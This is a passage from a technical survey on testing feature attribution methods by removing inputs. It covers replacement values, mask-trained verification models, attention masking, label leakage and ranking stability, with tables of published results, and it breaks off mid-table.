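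Their own replacement is an image fitted to the tested network. They describe an image by the strengths and phases of its spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradients to fine texture. They fix the strengths r at the dataset average and search for the phases φ that minimise

‖ g( F⁻¹( r e^(iφ) ) ) ‖².

F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image, and g is the network without its last layer. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros, so its scores depend only on its own constants. The fitted images differed greatly among nine networks, which suggests that no single image is empty for all of them. The fitted images did better than the fixed replacements when both requirements were considered together.

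The comparison is partly circular, because the search minimises nearly the same quantity Picard and colleagues use to measure removal. An image with features near zero also cannot be far from the training image with the smallest features, which limits its distance score. The results for partly replaced images are more informative, since the search did not optimise those mixtures. The researchers did not check whether their replacement recovers a known correct ranking of attributions, so the better trade-off does not show that the test is more accurate.

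### Does fitting the replacement bias the test?

Optimal ablation fits a constant to the tested classifier to keep the increase in loss as small as possible, so a large remaining increase is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the removed input. Fitting the constant does not by itself exaggerate this reliance, but it can hide it when the removed positions differ from image to image.

In the earlier example of photographs with a ball on the left or right of a lawn, a perfect attribution marks the ball, and the tester replaces those pixels with the matching pixels of one fixed picture. If the tester fits this picture using the same masks, the best solution is a lawn with two balls, one in each position. Replacing the marked pixels then puts the ball back where it was, so accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect attribution looks worthless.

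Li and Janson's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the replacement is independent of the input, and here the mask selects a different part of the picture for each class. Fitting the picture with masks chosen without regard to the image removes the benefit of painting two balls in this way. The tester should also use the same picture for every attribution method, because fitting one to each method's masks would give each method a different test.

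Fitted replacements also make classifiers harder to compare. If one network's accuracy falls by 20 points with its own fitted image and another's falls by 30 points with a different one, the second network may rely more on the removed pixels, or the search may have found a less neutral image for it. Picard and colleagues note that the search is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Repeating it from several starting points would show how much of the gap depends on the search.

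## Can a model be made to accept missing inputs?

A tester can adapt the network to missing inputs instead of fitting a replacement value to the network. One way is to train a model on examples with randomly missing inputs until it can handle them. Another is to leave the removed inputs out of the network's calculations, so that no replacement value is necessary.

### Training on random masks

In ROAR, the attribution method determines where the gaps in the training images go, so their positions can reveal the class. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proposed EVAL-X, which places the gaps at random. It keeps each input in a training example with probability 0.5 and otherwise replaces it with a marker value that never occurs in real data. The mask does not depend on the image or its label, so it carries no information about the class during training.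 The marker also lets the model distinguish a gap from a black pixel.

Training on these examples maximises

E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ],

where x is the input, y its class, r the random mask, m(x, r) the masked input, and q the probability that the verification model gives to the class. A perfectly trained model outputs p(y | x_K), the true probability of each class given the kept inputs. One such model can test every attribution method at every share of inputs removed.

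Training on random masks also prevents the leak in the earlier example with the coins A and B, where the tester always removed A and kept B only if it differed from A. A retrained model learned that rule and scored 75%. Random masks keep B equally often whether or not it matches A, so a model trained on them can only guess and scores 50%.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect a failure in methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train a selector network together with a predictor network that receives only the selected inputs. Because both networks are rewarded for correct predictions, the selector can classify the example itself and encode the answer in its choice of inputs.

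Suppose the task is to recognise the digits 0 to 9, and ten pixels along the top edge are black in every image. The selector recognises the digit and keeps only the first of these pixels for a "0", only the second for a "1", and so on. The kept pixel is always black, so only its position identifies the digit. The predictor learns this code, and so does any verification model trained on the same masks. Random masks leave each of the ten pixels visible with every digit, so a model trained on them does not learn to link position to digit, and its accuracy on the selector's masks is about 10%.

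Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector can encode the class by choosing a single input if the full set of inputs determines the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes. L2X came close to doing this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks. BASE-X is a control that optimises its selector in the same way as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

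| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

On chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X. Both results are close to guessing, since about half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

REAL-X also lost seven points on MNIST, even though its predictor and EVAL-X are trained on the same kind of masks. Its selector may have adapted to quirks of its predictor.

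The 11.4% for L2X is probably right, since one pixel gives little information about a digit, but EVAL-X gives weak evidence for it. During training, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image stays visible with probability 0.5, so about 392 are visible, and the number almost never falls outside the range from 350 to 434. An image with one visible pixel is therefore as unlike EVAL-X's training data as an image with a grey patch is unlike an ordinary classifier's, so even a small set of informative pixels could get a low score. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of inputs, but they acknowledge that training may not reach the optimum in practice. A safer design varies the share of hidden inputs during training to cover the shares used in the test.

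### Attributions that leak the class label

Random masks do not prevent label leakage if the tester computes the attributions for the correct class. Many attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, score the inputs separately for each class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that the scores for the true class can reveal which class it is.

Suppose a model estimates from medical notes whether a patient will return to hospital. Some notes contain both a warning sign and a reassuring sign, and half of these patients return. The model predicts a 50% chance of return from both signs together, 80% from the warning alone and 20% from the reassurance alone. An attribution for the true outcome ranks the warning first for patients who returned and the reassurance first for those who did not. If the tester keeps only the top-ranked sign, the model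 is right about all these patients, although nobody could be right about more than half of them from the complete notes.

The model does not use the mask as evidence here. It gives a correct probability for each partial note, but the tester used the outcome to decide which part to show. When the inputs ranked most relevant are removed first, the same ranking leaves the misleading sign in every note. Accuracy then falls to zero, far below guessing, and the attribution receives a better score because of this drop.

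Jethani and colleagues prove that this leak cannot occur on average if the ranking depends only on the input. Scores for the predicted class meet that condition, because the prediction is computed from the input. But if the ranking favours evidence for the prediction, a doctor who reads only the highlighted words may still mistake a probability of 52% for near certainty.

To fix this, they propose distribution-aware attribution, which ranks inputs higher the closer they keep the probabilities of all classes to those for the complete input. In the example, keeping either sign alone shifts the probability by 30 points, so the two signs rank equally. REAL-X is a distribution-aware method. Their own test restores the top-ranked inputs step by step and averages the log-probability of the true class. They prove that the best possible ranking on this test, among those made without the true label,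 is also distribution-aware.

### Training the classifier itself on masks

EVAL-X measures what a separate network can do with the kept inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that this network may not reflect what the original classifier uses. Training it to imitate the classifier's outputs rather than predict the true labels would not solve this problem. A perfect imitator gives the same output as conditional sampling, so it cannot show which of two identical sensors the classifier uses.

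Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier to handle missing words from the start. Each text appears twice in its training batch with the same label, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When the researchers removed random words, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

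The training also made the choice of replacement much less important. For ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, the best options were BERT's mask token and attention masking, which makes the network ignore the removed words. Averaging over substitutes from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it is meant to keep the text realistic. After the new training, the four methods that Hase and colleagues were able to compare gave nearly equal accuracy. The clearest remaining difference was 2.23 points between attention masking and zeros when 80% of the words were removed.

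Their main argument for this training concerns what importance scores reflect, rather than accuracy. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every score compares the output for a word with the output for the mask token. The classifier was never trained on that token, so the second output depends largely on the random starting weights. Two networks that learned the same thing about every word could then give different importance scores, even though people expect such scores to reflect what the model learned from its data.

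The training changed the test results considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The average drop was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for mask-trained ones. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the training also changed the ranking of two attribution methods. The table gives the loss of confidence in points when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. The Anchors method searches for a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same.

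| Method | Ordinary model | Mask-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it too easy to push an ordinary model's confidence up or down. The mask-trained model may also depend less on individual words, because it was trained to answer from fragments of text, and the scores cannot separate these two effects.

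Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) also trained time-series classifiers on corrupted inputs in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. They corrupted each training batch to a random degree and corrupted the test series in the same way, so the test did not introduce a new kind of input. They compared six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and several versions of SHAP, on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. The data were electrocardiograms, the FordA recordings and an artificial dataset in which the class depends on at least two of the inputs.

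Turbé and colleagues corrupt only time steps with positive scores. For one measure, they corrupt the highest-scored steps first and compute the area under the curve of the output's fall. For another, they combine this area with the result for the lowest-scored steps in a harmonic mean, which is high only if an attribution does well on both.

Neither research group has to justify testing a stand-in model, because each tests the model it would put into use. However, their approach cannot test a classifier already trained on complete inputs.

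### Fine-tuning a copy of the original

F-Fidelity, the test that Zheng and colleagues propose, starts from such a finished classifier. It works as follows:

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on training examples with up to 10% of their inputs removed at random.
2. Compute the attributions on the original classifier and take the s highest-scored inputs of each example.
3. Remove a random half of these s inputs, or a random selection equal to 10% of all inputs if that is fewer.
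4. Repeat the removal 50 times and average the change in the copy's accuracy.
5. Do the same with the remaining, lower-scored inputs.

In an image of 1,000 pixels with the top 400 selected, half of the selection would be 200 pixels, but the limit reduces this to 100. The copy is therefore never tested with more missing pixels than it was fine-tuned on. However, some of the top-ranked evidence always remains, so the test provides little information about what happens when all of it is gone.

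How much fine-tuning helps depends on the kind of data. The table gives accuracy in per cent with complete inputs and with a random 10% of them removed. Boiler is a dataset of sensor readings for detecting faults, and an LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Data and network | Original, complete | Original, 10% removed | Copy, complete | Copy, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.23 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 72.97 |
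| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.25 | 39.87 | 46.91 | 47.30 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.14 | 61.53 | 77.22 | 73.19 |
| Boiler, convolutional network | 82.22 | 57.92 | 86.39 | 63.89 |
| SST-2, LSTM | 82.45 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 79.24 |
| SST-2, transformer | 80.85 | 73.28 | 80.73 | 78.90 |

The ResNet improved most. On the SST-2 film reviews, missing words hardly affected the original LSTM, and Zheng and colleagues recommend a simpler test in such cases. On the boiler data, the fine-tuned copy of the convolutional model still lost over 22 points when inputs were missing, so fine-tuning did not always solve the problem.

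The next table shows how well each most-relevant-first test recovered the known order of six increasingly noisy versions of an attribution on a ResNet. Scores range from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (perfect recovery). "Partial removal" follows the same random procedure as F-Fidelity but uses the original classifier and has no 10% limit.

| Data and attribution | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
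|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In three of the four rows, partial removal was already perfect on the unchanged classifier, so fine-tuning did not improve it. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost exactly reversed the true order. Mask leakage may be the reason, because clean Grad-CAM maps leave object-shaped gaps while noisy maps leave scattered ones. Even F-Fidelity only partly recovered the true order in this case.

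### Does the copy still stand for the original?

Zheng and colleagues defend the copy on the grounds that it is about as accurate as the original on complete images and mostly makes the same predictions. They also report that removing more inputs during fine-tuning makes the copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original. On complete inputs, the boiler network's copy scored four points higher than its original and the vision transformer's copy scored three points lower, so those copies clearly differ from their originals.

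Even if the fine-tuned copy agrees with the original classifier on complete inputs, the two may rely on different inputs. Take the two sensors, a and b, that always give the same reading, and suppose the original uses only a. If fine-tuning sets each input to zero with a probability of 10%, a is missing and b is present in 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of the training examples. The original gets half of these wrong, so learning to use b would remove errors in 4.5% of the examples. Fine-tuning therefore favors a copy that uses b, which the original ignores. Afterwards, the two models still agree on every complete input, but deleting a lowers only the original's accuracy.

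Fine-tuning with random masks has a milder form of ROAR's weakness. Because the masks are random, learning the positions of the gaps doesn't help the model classify, but learning substitutes for the missing inputs still does. A short fine-tuning run with few missing inputs limits how much the model can learn, but it would still benefit from learning these substitutes.

Training a model on images with gaps also does not guarantee that it will ignore the gaps' shape. Balasubramanian tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on images with grey areas. The model had become robust to grey, but for classes such as sunglasses it still seemed to get correct answers from the outline of a greyed-out object. A network that has learned what sunglasses look like may recognise their grey silhouette even if no training mask had that shape.

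### Leaving pixels out of a convolutional network

Layer masking, Balasubramanian's own method, leaves the network's weights unchanged and treats every convolutional or pooling layer as follows:

1. Set the removed positions to zero.
2. Fill the removed positions next to the edge of the gap with the average of their kept neighbours, and repeat this inwards until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
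3. Apply the layer.
4. Update the mask so that an output position counts as kept if any of the inputs to it were kept.

Most convolutional networks average each feature over the whole image near their output. Layer masking divides this average by the share of positions kept. If half of the positions are masked to zero, an average of 0.3 becomes 0.6, so the masked positions do not dilute the feature.

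The filled strip is a small interpolation. Without it, the sharp jump from image to zeros triggers the network's edge filters. Balasubramanian measured the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over several removal orders and ways of dividing the image. The area was 0.388 when removed pixels were set to black, 0.450 with layer masking but zeros in the strip, and 0.560 with the full method. Most of the improvement over black therefore depended on interpolated values, though these come only from kept pixels.

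The next table gives the same area for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed in three orders.

| Treatment of removed patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were replaced with black or grey, removing random patches lowered accuracy faster than removing the most salient ones. By a deletion test, the saliency maps would appear worse than chance. Balasubramanian attributes this to the maze-like pattern that scattered squares form, which salient patches mostly avoid because they tend to form one block. With layer masking, removing salient patches lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, as expected if the maps identify patches the model relies on.

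Layer masking also improved the attributions. Balasubramanian computed LIME scores using black, grey and layer masking, then painted the 20 top-ranked patches grey. Accuracy was lowest for the scores computed with layer masking, at 33.4%, compared with 60.9% for grey and 70.1% for black. Layer masking did best even though the test used grey, which might have been expected to favour the scores computed with grey.

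### Attention masking in transformers

Transformers can leave out inputs more directly. Each attention layer updates a token by combining information from the others, using weights that sum to one. Attention masking sets the weights of the removed tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If the weights on three other tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The effect is similar to dropping patches from a vision transformer, except that the masked tokens stay in the sequence with zero weight.

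In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with five replacement values in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Such a model also accepts a question without an image, and its output in that case is the correct result for removing the whole image. The researchers took 100 yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture, removed the whole image by each method, and compared the answer probabilities with those for the question alone. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better.

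| Treatment of the image | Distance from the text-only answer | Average bias score | Bias score when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | −0.330 | 0.181 |
| Average image token | 1.38 | −0.608 | −0.154 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | −0.439 | 0.034 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.148 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 | 0.138 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.030 |

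A model processes a black or grey picture as an image, so its answers differ from those it gives without a picture. Attention masking made this difference much smaller but did not eliminate it, perhaps because the markers around the image and the position numbering still indicated that an image had been there.

The bias score comes from SHAP-style attributions and is higher when the text shifts the answer towards the one the model would give without the image. The 100 questions ranked in much the same order under all six treatments, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between attention masking and each of the others. The size of the score was less stable, and for wrong answers even its sign depended on the treatment. The high correlations may be partly due to the design, since the black, grey and blurred versions all used attention masking for the words of the question. The correlations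 are also between rankings of questions, not of attribution methods, so they do not show that a deletion test would rank the methods as consistently.

Attention masking removes a token's content cleanly, but it does not make the shortened input resemble the model's training data. Hase and colleagues still found large gains from training on masked inputs, which suggests combining the two approaches when the tester can train the model.

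### Credit for measurements that were never made

Sometimes inputs are missing before any test begins. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a transformer that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Four of its six groups of measurements are often unavailable: MRI brain scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype. For 307 patients with complete records, Kamalov hid every combination of these four groups and computed Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, for all six groups.

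The main measure is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that goes to hidden groups. If cognitive tests score 0.20, MRI 0.10 and a missing PET scan −0.05, the share is 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. The reference was either an average patient or a sample of real patients.

| Treatment of a missing group | Share with average patient as reference | Share with real patients as reference |
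|---|---|---|
| Average values plus a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Token left out of the sequence | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Learned placeholder token | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Average values | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Values predicted from the other groups | 20.7% | 22.6% |

The zero is an artefact, as Kamalov notes. If the fill equals the reference, the missing group's score must be zero, just as a black pixel's score is zero when the reference is black. With real patients as the reference, the flag, the placeholder and the left-out token did not differ significantly, but all three did better than either kind of fill without a flag. With four groups missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%.

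A group can receive credit even after its token is removed from the sequence, because its score depends on what the model's output is compared with. Suppose the model gives a patient with poor memory a 60% risk without a PET scan, because it has learned that such patients often have bad scans. If Kamalov's method inserts the scans of randomly chosen patients instead, the average risk may be 50%. The missing scan then gets a score of about 0.10, although the information came from the memory test. Filling in values predicted from the other groups may make this worse, since those values also contain the other groups' information about the patient.

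Kamalov holds that a faithful attribution gives a missing group no credit. That is reasonable if a score is supposed to describe evidence about the patient. But the scores also reflect how the model responds to a measurement being missing, which can be a real part of its behaviour. Either way, crediting missing groups can distort a deletion test on incomplete records. A missing scan may rank near the top of the removal order, and if the model already leaves its token out, removing it does not change the output.

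## Which replacement should a test use, and what should it report?

A tester who cannot retrain the classifier or leave inputs out of its calculations needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can determine which attribution method scores best. Covert and colleagues showed this by building deletion tests that each favoured a particular kind of attribution.

In one study, researchers trained a 14-layer convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits and computed 25 kinds of attribution by combining five ways of removing pixels with five ways of turning the results into scores. They then ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 digits, handling removed pixels in three ways: setting them to zero, using a surrogate model, and using a new classifier trained on digits with missing pixels. The surrogate is a network that learns to reproduce the original classifier's outputs when some pixels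 are hidden, which approximates conditional sampling.

The table shows results for attributions that use Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over sets of other pixels of every size. The tests recorded the classifier's loss instead of its class probability, so a good attribution has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score.

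| Attribution computed with | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with model trained on missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 / 0.134 | 0.466 / 0.100 | 0.690 / 0.054 |
| Marginal sampling | 6.797 / 0.125 | 1.451 / 0.025 | 1.781 / 0.023 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 / 0.347 | 3.151 / 0.014 | 3.728 / 0.015 |

Of the two attributions, one computed with zeros and one with the surrogate, the one that used the same replacement as the test had the higher deletion score. Its score was more than twice the other's when the test used zeros, and almost seven times the other's when the test used the surrogate.

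Using a deletion test with zeros to evaluate an attribution computed with zeros is circular, because both depend on how the output changes when pixels become zero. Both also miss pixels that are already zero, such as those in the open gap that distinguishes a handwritten 4 from a 9.

The model trained on missing pixels did not use the same removal method as any attribution, yet its results were close to the surrogate's. Both models estimate how likely each class is given the visible pixels, so attributions based on the same estimate score better with either model. Covert and colleagues note that a test with a newly trained model measures the information in the selected pixels, not faithfulness to the original classifier.

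### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared the same attribution methods in 40 versions of the deletion test. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, two differently trained ResNet-50 networks, and four patch sizes, from 25 to 5,000 patches per image. They also used five replacements:

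- the mean colour of the dataset
- content from a random training photograph
- a single colour drawn from the photograph itself
- a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, which is a form of interpolation
- inpainting by a diffusion model

The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods with most-relevant-first removal and 23 with least-relevant-first. In one example, when content from random training photographs replaced the removed inputs, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods in the most-relevant-first test and last in the least-relevant-first test. Using diffusion inpainting instead reversed these positions. A researcher who wanted a particular method to win could therefore look for a version that favours it.

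To judge how reliable a replacement is, Blücher and colleagues remove patches in random order and measure how long the classifier keeps recognising the original class. Let c be the class predicted for the intact image, n the number of patches, and x⁽ˢ⁾ the image after s patches have gone. Their score is

R = average over random orders of (1/n) Σ f_c(x⁽ˢ⁾), summed over s = 0 to n.

The reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score is the area under the curve for random removal, which many deletion tests already include as a control. A low score means that the classifier soon stops recognising the image even when patches are removed at random.

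Diffusion inpainting had the highest R. Content from other photographs had a low R because it is realistic but doesn't fit the rest of the image. Mean-coloured patches had a low R on the standard ResNet-50 but a high R on a ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images. The second network had apparently learned to ignore plain patches. So a replacement that is reliable for one network may not be reliable for another of the same design.

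The mean colour, the single colour and content from other photographs were more reliable with large patches, while both kinds of inpainting worked better with small ones.

When R was low, random removal outperformed established attribution methods in both removal orders, a clear sign that the test had failed. The most-relevant-first rankings agreed with one another when R was high.

But a high R does not prove that a replacement is good. A low R can reveal that a replacement confuses the classifier, but R cannot reveal that a replacement has restored the evidence it was meant to remove. Leaving the photograph unchanged would give the highest score, and a diffusion model that puts snow back behind a husky also keeps the classifier confident.

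### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues also propose a score that combines both removal orders. Let M be the area under the most-relevant-first curve and L the area under the least-relevant-first curve. A good attribution has a small M and a large L, so its gains over random removal are R − M and L − R. Adding them gives the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

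The two gains are added because R limits each of them. The most-relevant-first gain cannot exceed R, and the least-relevant-first gain cannot exceed 1 − R, so when R is 0.2 the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. For example, an attribution might have M = 0.10 and L = 0.55 under a harsh replacement with R = 0.20, which gives gains of 0.10 and 0.35. Under a gentler replacement with R = 0.70, it might have M = 0.40 and L = 0.85, which gives gains of 0.30 and 0.15. Each gain changes a lot, but their sum, the SRG, is 0.45 in both cases.

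The experiments showed this compensation. SRG reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, the variance across versions was 0.0110 for the most-relevant-first gain, 0.0128 for the least-relevant-first gain and 0.0005 for SRG. From these variances, the correlation between the two gains works out to about −0.98, so a replacement that raised one lowered the other by nearly the same amount.

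SRG did not remove the advantage of computing an attribution with the same replacement as the test. In a test with the simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with that algorithm and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour, while LRP scored 0.35. Shapley values therefore scored higher than LRP even without the match, but matching increased their lead from 0.05 to 0.12. The advantage was much smaller between similar replacements: when the test used the mean colour, matching raised the score by only 0.001 compared with using content from random training photographs.

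R cancels out of the formula for SRG, but L and M still depend on the replacement. SRG is close to zero for every method if the replacement restores everything that was removed, because both curves stay high, or if it ruins every prediction immediately, because both curves are low.

The combined score, SRG, did not stabilise the rankings when Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues got stable rankings because the replacements in that study removed relatively little information. Comparing more methods also makes it more likely that methods with similar scores will swap ranks, so the two results are not fully comparable. Still, the choice of replacement clearly matters even with SRG.

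Some later studies have still used SRG with a single replacement. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) used it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with each image's mean as the only replacement. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applied it to language models by blocking attention to the removed words, which at least avoids inserting a value.

Practice still varied in November 2026. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) used only the dataset mean as the replacement in its deletion and insertion tests. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose the mean colour in advance as its main replacement, removed pixels in both orders, and repeated the test using a blurred copy of the image as the replacement. Repeating the test makes the result more convincing, although blurred pixels still contain some of the removed content.

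### What does an image classifier use?

To find out what the original classifier uses, the tester should leave its weights unchanged and vary the replacement. Suppose a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, the two classes are equally common, and an attribution method marks the snow. The following procedure tests whether the classifier relies on the marked patches:

1. Choose the patch size, the share to remove, the replacements and the pass criteria before computing any results. If the tester chooses the replacement after seeing which method it favours, the ranking is uninterpretable.
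2. Use several replacements with different weaknesses, including at least one that the attribution method does not use itself. If the attribution succeeds only with its own replacement, the result may be circular.
3. Run a control with gaps of the same shape. Shift each attribution map by a random distance, wrapping it around at the edges, and remove the patches it now marks. If accuracy falls to about 50%, the real map has no room to do worse. If accuracy barely falls, check whether the replacement has restored the evidence.
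4. Remove the top-ranked patches, and in a separate run the lowest-ranked ones. If removing either set does equal damage, the test does not support the ranking. If the lowest-ranked patches do more damage under one replacement and less under another, the replacements are probably responsible.
5. Compare the replacements that passed the control. If they disagree about whether the marked patches matter, the test cannot settle the question for this classifier.

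The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, after the removal of 20% of the patches.

| Replacement | Shifted map (control) | Top-ranked patches | Lowest-ranked patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 80 | 58 | 87 |
| Black | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Interpolation | 85 | 69 | 88 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 89 | 88 | 89 |

The row for black can't be interpreted because the control result is already close to chance. The row for diffusion inpainting could mean that the classifier ignores the snow or that the inpainting model painted the snow back. If a separate snow detector still finds snow in most of the inpainted photographs, this row can't show whether the classifier uses snow.

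Removing the marked patches lowered accuracy by 22 points more than the control did when the replacement was the mean colour, and by 16 points more when it was interpolation. Both results are evidence that the classifier relies on the snow, but they don't show exactly how much, since the mean colour may add an effect of its own and interpolation may restore part of the snow. The tester could also use a baseline fitted to the network as a replacement, as long as they use the same one for every attribution method.

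### What does a sensor classifier use?

In sensor data, a replacement value can be a meaningful reading. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. When they replaced regions with random noise, the network classified those regions as water regardless of what they had shown before. Replacing a region with the lowest value in each channel also tends to make it look like water.

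One solution was to replace water pixels with the average background value of the same image, and background pixels with the average water value. This inserts evidence for the opposite class, so a large drop does not show what happens when the original evidence is only removed. The replacement value also depends on the pixel's class, so a verification model could learn the class from it.

Suppose a classifier uses two sensors to decide whether a machine has a faulty bearing. The bearing sensor records the motor's hum and, if the bearing is faulty, its knocking. The motor sensor records only the hum. The classifier subtracts the hum and is right 95% of the time. Faulty and normal recordings are equally common.

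To test whether the classifier uses the motor sensor, the tester first replaces all readings from both sensors and checks the prediction. If the classifier predicts "normal" with high confidence, the results for normal recordings cannot be interpreted, as in the earlier vibration example. The tester should therefore report results separately for each class, as the time-series results of Baer and colleagues also suggest.

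The tester then replaces only the motor sensor's readings. Suppose accuracy falls to 70% with the training mean and to 66% with readings from other recordings. The classifier evidently relies on this sensor, since both replacements cause a large drop. If only one had lowered accuracy, the replacement values themselves might have caused the drop.

On its own, however, the motor sensor carries no information about faults, so a verification model trained only on its readings scores 50%. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows for a simple linear model that a deletion test gives a suppressor importance whenever the suppressor is correlated with the disturbance in the other input. This result correctly identifies what the classifier uses, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which sensor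 detects the fault.

### What information remains in the recordings?

Now suppose an attribution method marks short stretches of the bearing sensor's recording, and the tester wants to know how much can still be learned about the fault without them. This requires a verification model and checks for leakage:

1. Train the verification model on complete recordings. If it cannot approach the original classifier's 95%, low accuracy after the removal may only mean that it learned poorly.
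2. Compute the attributions without using the correct labels. Otherwise the choice of stretches can reveal the answer, and the resulting accuracy is uninterpretable.
3. Run the earlier check for value leakage, which trains a model on fully replaced recordings. If it scores above 50% on new recordings, choose another replacement.
4. Use the mask-only classifier and the detector of filled positions described earlier. If the positions alone give 88% accuracy and the detector can find them, a model retrained on the same gaps may be reading the positions instead of the signal.
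5. Train the verification model on randomly placed gaps instead, covering the lengths and shares that the test will use. Then apply the gaps from faulty recordings to normal ones. If the model predicts more faults than it does with gaps from other normal recordings, it still responds to the positions, and its accuracy is uninterpretable.
6. Compare the removal of the marked stretches with the removal of random stretches of the same lengths. If accuracy is 62% in both cases, the test cannot show that the marked stretches held more information than others.

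Suppose the recordings pass these checks, and accuracy is 62% without the marked stretches and 91% without random ones. The marked stretches then held most of the information about the fault that this model could use. The result does not show whether the original classifier used them, because the final comparison did not include that classifier.

A non-significant result is not enough to conclude that removal made no difference, because a small test set can easily miss a real drop in performance. *GARLIC* (2026), a study of intensive-care signals, uses an equivalence test instead. It keeps the top-ranked half of the inputs and tests whether performance stays within a margin of the result with all inputs, 5% for one performance measure and 10% for another. A tester should choose such margins before seeing the results.

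### Comparison with a published checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its ten items, R1 to R10, cover the model and its output, the size of the features, the attribution's reference, how it represents missing inputs, its sampling or path, its mathematical guarantees, its computing budget and random seeds, sanity checks, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

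The checklist covers some things that the procedure above does not. It includes a sanity check in which the researcher randomises the model's weights or the training labels and confirms that the attribution changes. It also covers how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. But it describes the attribution in much more detail than it describes the test.

| Information needed to interpret a deletion test | Does the checklist ask for it? |
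|---|---|
| Model, output and feature size | Yes, in R1 and R2 |
| The attribution's own reference and way of removing inputs | Yes, in R3 and R4 |
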